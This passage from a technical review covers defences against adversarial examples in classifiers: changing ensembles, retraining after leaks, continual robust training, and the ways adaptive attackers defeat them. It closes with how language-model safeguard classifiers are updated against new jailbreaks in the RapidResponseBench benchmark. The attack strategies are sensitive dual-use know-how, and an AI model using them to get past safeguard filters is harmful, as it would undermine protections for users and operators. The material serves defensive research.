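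In the adaptive tests, the attacker also could not read the secret bits. That assumption is reasonable for a detector on a company's own servers, but an attacker may be able to read bits stored on a phone or in a car as easily as the model's weights.

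## Does changing the model after release stop new examples?

An attacker with a copy of a released model can prepare adversarial examples in private. Developers can make that copy out of date by having the product retrain its model, switch between several models, or adjust the model to each input. Security engineers call this approach moving target defence. It stops many examples made against the old model but does much less against attackers who expect the model to change. Several published defences lost most of their claimed robustness when other researchers designed attacks that accounted for the changes.

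### Private copies on each device

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory model and its training data and knows how the defence works, but can't read the random numbers that each device generates. When a device is idle, it copies the factory model and adds random noise to the weights. For each table of weights M, the noise lies between w × min(M) and w × max(M), where w sets the strength of the noise. The noise damages the copy, so the device retrains it until its accuracy on held-back images stops improving. The device repeats this with fresh noise until it has a set of private models, 20 by default.

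To classify an image, the device runs the private models and returns their most common answer. If too few models give that answer, the device flags the image as adversarial and can ask a person to classify it. At the strictest setting, it flags the image if even one model gives a different answer.

The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs in 43 categories. Song and colleagues made the adversarial examples with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Every example fooled the factory model. Against a single newly trained model, the success rate was 6.7% for MNIST, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 and 7.2% for the road signs.

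The device detected about half of the attacks with 3 private models and more than 90% with 20. With enough noise in the weights, the majority answer was correct for 98% of the adversarial examples on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs.

The strictest setting also flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, though requiring only 60% agreement reduced this to 5–10%. On road signs, a false-alarm rate of 4% was enough to raise accuracy on ordinary signs above 99% and stop nearly all attacks, assuming the person consulted never makes a mistake. Answering a query about one ordinary sign in 25 would demand a lot of a driver.

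Retraining a noisy copy was up to four times faster than training from scratch, taking 11 to 18 passes through the data instead of 22 to 44. Twenty road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a small computing board of the kind used in vehicles. To save time when classifying, the device can start with three models and add more until enough agree. It needed 3.1 models on average at the loosest setting and 8.4 at the strictest, which made classification up to five times faster than running all 20.

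### Why independent mistakes matter

Suppose a device has five private models and an adversarial example fools each with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. But the same 10% failure rate can give very different results if the models tend to fail on the same images:

| How the failures are related | Chance of fooling a majority |
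|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% |
| Half the examples fool no model, and the rest fool each with probability 0.2 | 2.9% |
| The models always fail together | 10% |

In the last case, adding more models doesn't help at all. Comparing the models' answers may not help either, because it can't detect an attack when they all give the same wrong answer. But Song and colleagues found that fooled models tended to give different wrong answers, which makes the attack easier to detect.

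Their results also suggest that the failures are not independent. They trained 20 new models for each dataset and found that all 20 agreed on 49% of the adversarial examples, almost always on the correct answer. If each model had failed independently at the rates given above, all 20 would have been right on about 25% of the digit examples, 2% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 23% of the road signs. This comparison is rough because the two measurements may not have used exactly the same examples, but it suggests that some images fool many of the models while others fool none.

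The failure rate also depends on the attack. The smallest change that fools the factory model only just crosses its decision boundary, so a new model with a slightly different boundary will often get the image right. Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more often but were easier for people to notice. If an attacker can raise the failure rate to 60% per model, a vote among five independent models fails 68% of the time, more often than a single model.

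Retraining a copy from the factory model's weights takes less computation than training from scratch, but it protects less well because the copy stays more similar to the factory model. On MNIST, models trained from scratch stopped nearly every attack, while the retrained copies stopped noticeably fewer.

### Attackers who retrain at home

The device's random numbers are secret but its retraining process is not, so an attacker can run that process with other random numbers to produce ten models, then search for an image that fools all ten. The attacker can test the image on an eleventh model that was not used in the search. If the image fools that model too, it has a good chance of fooling the victim's models, which come from the same process. Song and colleagues allow for such an attacker in their assumptions, but they tested only examples made against the factory model.

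*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a related defence against this kind of attack. The defender waits for a batch of altered images, then adversarially trains a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attackers trained ten such models of their own and made examples that raised the average loss across all ten.

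On CIFAR-10, the new model kept 54.1% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for a fixed, adversarially trained model that the attackers could study directly. On MNIST, the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%. Keeping the random numbers secret therefore improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points, but the model still got almost half the images wrong. Accuracy was 72.1% when the examples came from a standard attack on one fixed model, which would have made the benefit look three times as large.

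Chen and colleagues didn't directly test Song and colleagues' design, which uses a vote among many models and doesn't train them on adversarial examples. The defence they tested is also impractical for a phone or car, because it needs a full run of adversarial training for every batch of inputs.

### Pools of models that expire

A device that keeps the same private models for months gives an attacker time to learn about them by sending queries. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) limits this by replacing its pool of models after a fixed number of queries. In the paper's tests, each pool had ten models and expired after 1,000 queries, and the system prepared replacement pools in advance.

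The system makes each model by adding noise to a base model's weights and retraining it on differently rotated, shifted or otherwise altered pictures, to make the models less alike. It then adversarially trains some of them. A detector measures how far each input is from the training data. The system sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained models and ordinary ones to the rest, and returns the answer of the most confident model in the chosen group. Ordinary users therefore avoid most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes.

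On CIFAR-10, the results with the more sensitive of two detector settings were:

| Attack | Undefended model | Fixed model with adversarial training | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.0% | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.1% | 14.5% | 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| SPSA, which uses only queries | 39.0% | 59.1% | 75.1% |

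The less sensitive setting raised ordinary accuracy to 83.3% but reduced accuracy under projected gradient descent to 28.2%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 77 of 255 steps, so these figures are not comparable with results at the usual limit of 8 steps.

They also provide little evidence about how the pool would withstand a direct attack. The three gradient-based attacks had access to the base model but not to the models in the pool, so they measured how well examples transferred from one to the other. The fixed model's near-zero accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack suggests that the attack targeted it directly, in which case the comparison favours Morphence-2.0.

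A separate experiment shows the effect of replacing the pool more clearly. Amich and colleagues made adversarial examples by querying the first pool and sent the successful ones to the four later pools. About 87% of them stopped working on MNIST, but only about 21% did on CIFAR-10. Examples also transferred easily within a pool. Before any adversarial training, 86% of the fast gradient sign examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 model also fooled another, even though the models had trained on different alterations of the pictures. Without the alterations, the figure was 95%.

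These rates are far above the 17% that Song and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Different attacks and much larger pixel changes probably explain much of the gap. A defender can't assume that a low transfer rate measured with one attack will hold for others.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested the original Morphence, DeepMTD and two other moving target defences. DeepMTD, as they describe it, works like Song and colleagues' design. The task was detecting malicious software rather than recognising images. The classifier received a list of a program's features, such as the permissions it requests, and the attacker could add or remove features only in ways that should leave the program working.

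Their main attack needed no access to the models or the training data. The attacker sent the system up to about 1,500 programs, recorded the answers, and used them to train four substitutes: a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker then altered a malicious program until it fooled at least three of the four, and sent it to the real system. At best, 96.3% and 96.1% of these programs evaded the system on two Android datasets, and 42.3% did on a Windows dataset, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. On the Android datasets, about 100 recorded answers were often enough for a very effective attack.

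When a program got past DeepMTD or Morphence, it did so on all 100 repeated attempts. Both systems give the same answer to the same program until they replace their models, so the attacker has a fixed target between replacements. Most of the defences did no better than a single adversarially trained network.

A defence called StratDef, which combines very different kinds of models, did better: the substitute-model attack succeeded against it less than 1% of the time on one Android dataset. This fits the point about independent mistakes, since different kinds of models are less likely to share weaknesses. But a simpler attack, which copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the system classified it as harmless, was much more effective against StratDef on that dataset. This attack's average success rate across all the defences, including some that never change, was between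 69% and 90%, depending on the dataset.

Malware features are very different from pixels, so the exact rates may not apply to a lane detector. But the result does show that an attacker can defeat a changing system without knowing that it changes.

### Adapting to each input

A model can also change in response to each input, rather than on a schedule. In runtime masking and cleansing, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the system stores adversarial training examples with their correct labels. When an input arrives, the system finds the most similar stored examples, briefly retrains the network on them, and then classifies the input. The attacker therefore has to choose an image before the model that will classify it exists.

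An attacker can get around this by simulating the defence. Chen and colleagues' attack starts with an image that fools the original model and runs the adaptation on it to produce a second model. It then searches for an image that fools both models on average, runs the adaptation on that image, and adds the resulting model to the collection. After several rounds, it selects the image that did best against the model adapted to it. The attack works without the defender's random numbers because an image that fools many possible adapted models will probably fool the real one too.

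With an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, runtime masking and cleansing had 94.2% accuracy under a standard attack on the original model, but 8.0% under the new attack. With an adversarially trained model, accuracy fell to 39.6%, below the 44.3% the same model achieved without adapting. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports a similar drop in accuracy for an extended version of the method, from 71.7% to 23.5% with an adversarially trained model.

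Another method, DENT, adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to make its answers more decisive. Its developers reported gains of more than 20 percentage points over adversarially trained models, but Chen and colleagues found gains of less than 3 points.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation or other repeated calculation on each input. Some altered the image before classification, as the purifiers described earlier do, and others altered the network's internal calculations. The researchers chose a suitable attack for each defence and also measured the same classifier without the defence. All the results below are for CIFAR-10, and all but one allow changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel:

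| What the defence does | Earlier result | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer designed to settle at stable values | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal signals (limit of 2 steps) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all categories together | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
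| Makes two altered views of the image give the same answer | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step to improve a learned measure of the image | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes a second network rate the image as unaltered | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that a second network has learned to expect | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

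The developers reported the earlier results themselves, except for the 34.5%. Croce and colleagues got that figure when they rebuilt a defence whose developers had claimed 50% and repeated the original kind of test.

Four of the nine defences lost more than half of their earlier robust accuracy. Four others did worse than the classifier alone, but three of those differences were 2 percentage points or less, so it is safer to say that these defences added nothing. The last defence in the table made the largest real improvement, raising robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but several of the fixed classifiers did much better on their own and ran far faster.

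Some of the original tests were weaker than they seemed. The AutoAttack bundle returns the unaltered image when it can't fool the model it is attacking. Some developers had run it on a robust classifier and then tested the full defence on its output, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. For the defence in the first row, this test gave 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images that had not fooled the robust classifier, accuracy was 52.2%.

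The defence that raises a classifier's confidence in its first answer failed for a different reason. It doesn't normally change the answer, so it could only hide the gradients that an attacker would use. An attack that needs only the final label reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

Croce and colleagues still consider this family of defences promising, and their results don't rule out a better one. Dou and colleagues' 2026 purifier belongs to the same family, and its developers did attack the whole system. A developer who claims that such a defence works should at least show that the complete system does better than its fixed classifier under the best attack found for each.

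### Recovering after a leak

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the current version private unless someone breaks in and steals it. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system called Neo for use after such a theft. When the company discovers the leak, it replaces the stolen version with a new one and adds a filter that looks for adversarial examples made against the old one.

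The company makes the versions differ by adding unrelated pictures to each category during training. For instance, one version of an animal and vehicle classifier might learn to label stop signs as "cat", while another learns a different association. The added pictures barely affect ordinary classification but change how the model responds to other inputs.

The new version alone is a poor defence. Without the filter, examples made against leaked versions still succeeded against the next version 86.6% of the time on average, compared with 97.2% against the leaked ones. The filter therefore has to provide nearly all the protection. It runs each input through the new model and every leaked one, then calculates each model's loss for the label that the new model gives. An attacker has optimised the example for a leaked model, so that model's loss should be unusually low.

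For example, a leaked model might give an altered image's wrong label a probability of 99.9%, while the new model gives it 70%. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the losses are 0.001 and 0.357, a difference of about 0.36. For an ordinary image, the probabilities might be 95% and 94%, a difference in loss of about 0.01. The company uses ordinary images to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms it will accept.

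Shan and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified case. It assumes that the two models' scores differ by a constant amount D near the adversarial example and that the loss is the squared distance from the attacker's target score. If the attack gets within a distance a of the target on the leaked model, the loss on the new model is higher by at least D × (D − 2a). With D = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.15. If the attacker deliberately stops at a = 0.25, the guaranteed difference is zero. Such an example may also be less likely to fool the new model.

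Neo's developers tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, face recognition and skin-cancer images. They counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20% of attacks got through, and by that measure Neo survived 7 to 10 leaks. Seven attacks designed to get around it typically reduced that number by less than one. Existing methods for training models with different weaknesses could not reliably survive even one leak. These are the developers' own tests, and the 20% limit is generous to the defender, since an attacker can try several times.

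Neo also depends on the company noticing each leak and keeping the replacement model secret. A medical service running on a guarded server can do this. But a phone manufacturer that sends the replacement to every customer also sends it to the attacker, who can then make examples directly against the new model and its filter.

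## Can a released classifier learn a new attack without forgetting old ones?

A developer who learns how a new attack works can train the released model against it and send out an update. But this training changes the same weights that made the model resist earlier attacks, so it can undo some of the old protection, which researchers call forgetting. (A network can also lose robustness when it learns an unrelated task, as Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*.) Developers can prevent much of the forgetting by including the old attacks in each update. All the published methods depend on somebody noticing the new attack and passing on usable information about it.

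### Two limits and a grace period

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, define continual adaptive robustness, the goal introduced earlier, in formal terms. Let K(t) be the set of attacks that the developer knows about at time t. This set only grows. Let L(t) be the union error, which is the share of images on which at least one attack in K(t) fools the current model. The developer chooses two error limits and a grace period, Δt, and has to keep

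- L(t) ≤ δ_unknown if the developer learned of any attack less than Δt ago
- L(t) ≤ δ_known at all other times.

δ_known is smaller than δ_unknown, so the developer may have a higher error rate while an attack is recent. In the following invented example, the limits are 40% and 70%, and the grace period is seven days.

| Day | Event | Error on old attacks | Error on new attack | Union error | Limit in force | Breached? |
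|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Only the old attacks are known | 35% | – | 35% | 40% | No |
| 0 | A research group publishes a new attack | 35% | 72% | 75% | 70% | Yes |
| 3 | The developer releases an update | 46% | 30% | 50% | 70% | No |
| 7 | The grace period ends | 46% | 30% | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| 9 | The developer releases a second update | 34% | 32% | 39% | 40% | No |

The breach on day 0 happens because the original model is not resistant enough to an attack type it wasn't trained on. A faster update could have shortened this breach but not prevented it. The breach on day 7 is due to forgetting, because the first update handles the new attack well enough but raises the error on the old ones from 35% to 46%.

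The definition is lenient in some ways. During the grace period, the looser limit covers the old attacks as well as the new one. If the developer learns of a new attack every five days, seven-day grace periods overlap and the strict limit never applies. The grace period also starts only when the developer learns of the attack, however long other people have been using it. The version in *Position* partly corrects this by applying the looser limit to attack types that only the attacker knows, and it adds a limit on the error rate for ordinary inputs.

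Dai and colleagues describe two simple strategies that a better method has to beat. The first is to retrain the model from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one appears, which is slow enough to need a long grace period. The second is to train one model to resist unseen attacks as well as possible and never update it. This requires no time for updates, but the strict limit would have to be very generous, given the earlier results for unchanged models.

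### When the developer sees only examples

Adversarial resilience, the more demanding goal in *Position*, applies when a developer has only the altered inputs that people send to the product. When attackers start using a new type of attack, the model's error must stay within the strict limit on older types and within the looser limit on all types, including the new one. The developer then has a grace period to produce a model that meets the strict limit on all of them. Here the grace period starts when the attacker begins using the new type, whether or not the developer has noticed. Accuracy on ordinary inputs must stay high throughout.

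A released classifier is much harder to train against a new attack because the usual methods need information that the developer doesn't have. Adversarial training calculates the loss from the correct label, and many penalties compare the altered image with the original. *Position* suggests asking people to label a few suspicious inputs, or using a generative model to estimate the original image. But the developer would then also have to protect the generative model, or the detector that flags suspicious inputs, from attack.

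The developer also has to update the model from very few examples, since each one may be an attack that has already succeeded, whereas adversarial training normally needs a great many. If attackers know that the model learns from its inputs, they can poison it by sending inputs designed to make the next update worse. Even without new attacks, a model that keeps updating on ordinary inputs may gradually lose the robustness it had at release. *Position* leaves open what must be assumed about attackers and defenders for resilience to be feasible.

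### Continual robust training

Dai and colleagues propose a method for the easier goal, where the developer knows how each new attack works:

1. Before release, the developer adversarially trains the model against one attack type for 100 epochs, using a ten-step search to make each example.
2. When a new attack type becomes known, the developer generates examples of it from the training images.
3. The developer trains the current model for another 10 epochs. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is 0.001 instead of the initial 0.1.
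4. The updated model replaces the old one, and the developer repeats the process for the next attack.

In step 3, the developer must also decide how much to train on the old attacks. Training only on the new attack is simple but causes the most forgetting. The most thorough option is to run every known attack on every image and train on whichever gives the highest loss, but this takes longer as the number of attacks grows. A compromise, adapted from work by Croce and Hein, uses one attack per batch of images and picks each attack in proportion to the model's recent loss on it. If the recent loss is 0.6 on the new attack and 0.3 on the only old one, the developer uses the new attack for about two thirds of the batches.

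The method also adds a penalty to the loss, both before release and during updates. Let h(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the categories for image x, before it converts them to probabilities. The penalty is

λ · (1/m) Σᵢ max ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖,

where m is the number of training images, x′ can be any permitted variant of xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a network might score an image 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the attack that changes these scores most might turn them into 3 and 3. The distance between the two lists is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, so with λ = 0.5 this image adds about 1.12 to the sum. To save time, Dai and colleagues approximate the maximum with a single-step search.

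The penalty is closely related to the variation penalty described earlier, but it measures the distance between an altered image and the original rather than between two altered versions. For the same network outputs, the variation penalty is always between one and two times as large.

### The theorem behind the penalty

Take two attack types, C₁ and C₂, with average worst-case losses L₁ and L₂, and suppose that L₁ is the larger. The theorem says that for n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

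L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ (A₁ᵢ + A₂ᵢ) + D.

A₁ᵢ is the largest change that an attack of type C₁ can make to the network's scores for image i, and A₂ᵢ is the corresponding maximum for C₂. M₁ is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as the scores change.

D allows for the n images being only a sample. It equals M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images, a maximum loss of 1 and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014. This seems too small by a factor of two, because the proof treats the difference between the two losses on an image as having a range of M₂, when it can lie between −M₂ and M₂. Doubling D makes little practical difference with this many images.

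The main step of the proof bounds how much the two losses can differ for a given image. They differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the scores under the two attacks. The first attack moves the scores by at most A₁ᵢ and the second by at most A₂ᵢ, so the two sets of attacked scores are at most A₁ᵢ + A₂ᵢ apart, and the losses differ by at most M₁(A₁ᵢ + A₂ᵢ). For example, if M₁ is 1 and the attacks can move the scores by at most 0.3 and 0.2, the losses differ by at most 0.5.

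Unlike the earlier theorem about unforeseen attacks, this one doesn't require one attack type to contain the other. But it is little help with an attack that the developer doesn't know yet, because the penalty used before release lowers the A term only for the known attack, and the A term for the other attack may stay large. The theorem also requires a loss that changes gradually with the scores. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 when the model's answer becomes wrong, so the bound doesn't apply directly to robust accuracy. The theorem is a reason to try the penalty, but experiments have to show whether it works.

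Dai and colleagues checked the connection by taking a model trained on Euclidean changes and updating it to resist spatial distortions as well. The gap between the loss on attacked images and the loss on ordinary ones grew as the attacks moved the scores further. The penalty reduced both the gap and the movement in scores. Without the penalty, the union loss rose during the update.

### Forgetting in a sequence of four attacks

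The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and introduced four attack types in order: Euclidean changes, spatial distortions, per-pixel changes and recolouring. Training on only the newest attack caused severe forgetting. After the model learned spatial distortions, its accuracy under the Euclidean attack dropped from 69.7% to 45.5%. When it then learned per-pixel changes, its accuracy under spatial distortions dropped from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty, these accuracies dropped less, from 69.8% to 62.2% and from 61.5% to 47.3% respectively.

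The final results after all three updates were:

| Attacks used in each update | Penalty | Unaltered images | Euclidean | Spatial | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | No | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest only | Yes | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| One per batch | No | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
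| One per batch | Yes | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| All, keeping the worst | No | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

With one attack per batch, the penalty raised union accuracy from 29.44% to 34.92%, the 5.48-point gain that Dai and colleagues highlight. Continuing to train on old attacks made a bigger difference, raising union accuracy from 2.5% to 29.4% even without the penalty. Running all the attacks on each batch did slightly better than the penalty, but the last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4.

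Retraining from scratch on the worst of the four attacks gave 37.4% and took about 61 hours. The whole continual process, including initial training, took about 27 hours. With a one-day grace period, the developer could finish an update in time but not a full retraining.

Much of the penalty's benefit came before any update. The initial model had trained only on Euclidean changes, but with a penalty of strength λ = 1 its union accuracy over all four attacks was already 31.3%, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. This was slightly better than the accuracy of the model without the penalty after three updates. Three updates with the penalty added less than 4 points.

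The first of those updates made the model more vulnerable to an attack that the developer didn't yet know about. As the model learned spatial distortions, its accuracy under per-pixel changes dropped from 34.0% to 15.4%, and its union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 15.3%. In a real product, a developer who tested the update only on known attacks would miss this loss.

The order of the attacks also mattered. When Dai and colleagues started with per-pixel changes and introduced Euclidean changes last, the penalty raised final union accuracy by only one point, from 37.2% to 38.2%. Even the 37.2% reached without the penalty was higher than the original order's result with the penalty. A developer who can choose which attack to train on first may gain more from that choice than from the penalty, but nobody yet has a reliable rule for choosing.

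The results on other datasets were less favourable. On ImageNette, the penalty raised final union accuracy from 36.3% to 42.6%, but retraining from scratch reached 55.3%. When the updates ran for 25 epochs instead of 10, the penalty lowered union accuracy after two of the three updates. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally didn't help.

Dai and colleagues also tested the penalty in a single update on 144 pairs of old and new attacks, again on ImageNette. It improved union accuracy for most pairs. When a model trained on Euclidean changes learned the snow attack, the gain was 7.85 points. The paper's introduction gives this as the largest gain, but its results also include a gain of 8.66 points for a model that was trained on spatial distortions and then learned a kaleidoscope pattern. A penalty based on random noise, which takes less computation, helped before release but often made results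 worse during updates.

The researchers searched for new adversarial examples against each updated model, so these experiments let attackers respond to the update, at least within known attack types. In the main sequence, they used AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, for Euclidean and per-pixel changes, but only 20 search steps for spatial distortions and recolouring. A longer search might lower the accuracy measured against those last two. The model's resistance to a broad range of attacks also remained very poor. Across twelve types, the penalty raised the union accuracy of a model trained only on Euclidean changes from 0.1% to 5.9%.

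### Two other ways to learn new attacks

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, propose a system, CAD, that learns each new attack from a handful of examples. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, propose one called DDeR, which gives each attack its own small part of the network. The results are not directly comparable with each other or with continual robust training, because the developer and the attacker know different things in each case:

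| | Continual robust training | CAD | DDeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gets for each new attack | A way to generate it | 10 labelled examples per category | A full labelled training set altered by the attack |
| What changes from one attack to the next | The attack type | The search procedure or the kind of pixel limit | The search procedure or the kind of pixel limit |
| How the system retains old attacks | It trains on them again | It stores averages of their features | It keeps a separate router for each, and stores statistics of their features |
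| What the attacker targets | The updated model | The original classifier, without knowing about the defence | The classifier, with standard attacks not designed to mislead the router |

CAD leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network trained on adversarial examples. For every new attack, the second network gets a new set of output categories. On a dataset with ten categories, an ordinary cat might be category 3, and a cat altered by the second new attack would be category 23. The system divides the category number by ten and keeps the remainder, so both count as "cat". This lets the network learn what a new attack does to cats without redefining what it has already learned about them.

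Each update adds weights only for the new categories and leaves the feature extractor fixed. To limit forgetting, the system stores one average feature vector for each category and attack, and trains on these averages again. A third, much smaller network uses each input to set how much weight the original classifier and the second network receive.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, CAD's accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% on the initial attack and the eight that followed. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 88.1%, close to the undefended classifier's 89.8%. But all nine attacks were gradient-based searches for per-pixel changes, and several were minor variations on one another, so a system that had learned one had already learned a good deal about the rest.

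The more varied test on CIFAR-10 used four kinds of limits on pixel changes, including a cap on how many pixels the attacker may change. CAD's average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after eight more attacks. A version that trained a separate network for every attack, with plentiful examples and no memory limit, stayed at about 95%. The shortage of examples and memory therefore probably explains most of the decline. Without CAD's safeguards against forgetting, the error rate on two of the earliest attacks exceeded 50% by the end.

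Wang and colleagues also suggest that the system might eventually need no more updates. After it learned 30 simulated attacks, its accuracy on four unseen ones levelled off at about 89%. But these four again closely resembled the initial attack, and all were limited to per-pixel changes, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle warping, snow or stickers.

The largest uncertainty is how well CAD would withstand an attacker who knows about it. The researchers made the adversarial examples against the original classifier, so they did not test attacks designed to exploit the second network or the small network that weights the answers. If an attacker could get the small network to classify an altered image as ordinary, the system would rely mainly on the original classifier, whose accuracy under these attacks is close to zero. Wang and colleagues intend the system to run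 in the cloud, which makes such weaknesses harder to find, but anyone with a copy could search for them directly.

DDeR starts with a large pre-trained network and keeps its weights fixed. It adds a set of small trainable modules, called experts, and one router for each attack. The router selects which experts to use and how to combine them. To learn a new attack, DDeR adds a router and updates the experts by averaging their old and new weights.

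Incoming images aren't labeled with the attack, if any, used to alter them, so another component, the sentinel, has to choose the router. To train the sentinel without keeping old images, DDeR stores the mean and spread of the features from each earlier attack and generates artificial features from them.

On ImageNet, after learning five attacks in sequence, DDeR's accuracy was between 67.4% and 69.8% under each attack and 70.3% on ordinary images. A previous method that stores and reuses old examples had between 56.8% and 59.4% under the attacks and 61.0% on ordinary images. DDeR also did better than that method on five attacks it had not trained on, including fog and snow, with accuracy between 47.5% and 60.5%.

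These tests may not have found the worst cases. In a longer sequence of seven attacks, accuracy was 60.7% under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 62.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with the same limit on pixel changes. A 20-step search should normally find more errors than a single step. When it finds fewer, either the search is working poorly or the researchers have not run it directly against the finished system. DDeR also uses only the highest-scoring experts, and a sudden change in which experts it uses can disrupt a gradient search, as happened with the k-Winners defence described earlier.

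The reported union accuracy of 38.2% over three kinds of pixel limits is also doubtful and may be too high. It equals the accuracy under the most damaging of the three attacks, and the same is true of all six methods in the comparison. That can only happen if every image a model classifies correctly under the most damaging attack is also classified correctly under the other two, which is unlikely for seven different models.

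An adaptive attacker would probably target the sentinel, looking for a change to the image that sends it to an unsuitable router and also fools the experts that router selects. No one has tried this yet, so DDeR's results show that separate routers reduce forgetting under standard attacks, but not that they would resist an attacker who has studied the update.

### Who notices the attack?

All three methods start once the developer knows about the attack. This is a fair assumption for published attacks, but a much weaker one for attacks that criminals have found. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, against such attacks, their method would need a monitoring system to detect the attack and work out how to reproduce it.

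A classifier that gives a wrong answer with high confidence doesn't produce an error message. People may still report some mistakes, such as an unwanted text message that got through a company's filter. But an intruder who has fooled a face recognition system has good reason not to report it. In the timeline above, attackers could have been using the new attack for 60 days before day 0, and the developer would still have had the full seven days to recover.

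Collecting examples is also harder than CAD's experiments imply. Ten examples in each of 100 categories means 1,000 labelled adversarial images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, reviewers would have to check about a million random images to find that many. Reports from users could reduce the work considerably, but they might not cover every category. For example, an attacker who only wants cars to ignore stop signs has no reason to alter other road signs.

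The labels also have to be correct. In the experiments, they came from the training set, so they were as reliable as the dataset. Wang and colleagues expect a real system to get its examples from web crawlers, security staff and users, and some of those users could be attackers. With ten examples per category, one false report makes up a tenth of the system's examples of that category under the new attack.

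For continual robust training, the developer has to describe the whole attack type, not just provide examples. Suppose a security team receives five photographs of stop signs with stickers on them. Before training, the team has to decide which sizes, colours and positions of sticker the next attacker might use. A description that is too narrow may protect the classifier only against stickers like those in the photographs, while one that is too broad may needlessly lower its accuracy on ordinary signs.

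The 3.4 hours that Dai and colleagues report cover only the training. A manufacturer would also have to test the new model and install it on every device. The old iPhone described earlier still had several model files identical to those on a much newer system, so some users can remain exposed long after the model is retrained.

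## How are language-model safeguards tested against new jailbreaks?

Many companies protect a language model with a safeguard classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that screens prompts, replies or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They can retrain the classifier far more often than the main model. If it runs on their own servers, they can also replace it without waiting for customers to install an update. Several tests therefore measure how well a classifier recovers after a new jailbreak appears. In other tests, people search for new jailbreaks against a system that doesn't change.

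### Updating from a handful of examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, around six jailbreak strategies. They ran each strategy on three separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The first group supplied examples for the defender, the second tested the same strategy on other requests, and the third tested an altered version of the strategy. The defender had to protect GPT-4o and two smaller models with Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta that checks each prompt before the model receives it.

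The defender gets only examples of each attack, not the full description that continual adaptive robustness assumes. The benchmark also assumes that the company can identify successful jailbreaks by reviewing replies that users have already received.

All the update methods start by multiplying the examples. A language model reads one observed jailbreak and writes similar ones for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The defender then combines these variants with harmless prompts and uses them in one of five ways:

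- retrain the filter on them
- write text-matching rules that block them
- train a very simple classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt
- show the filter the five most similar known jailbreaks whenever it checks a prompt
- add a short reminder to users' prompts, worded to neutralise the attack.

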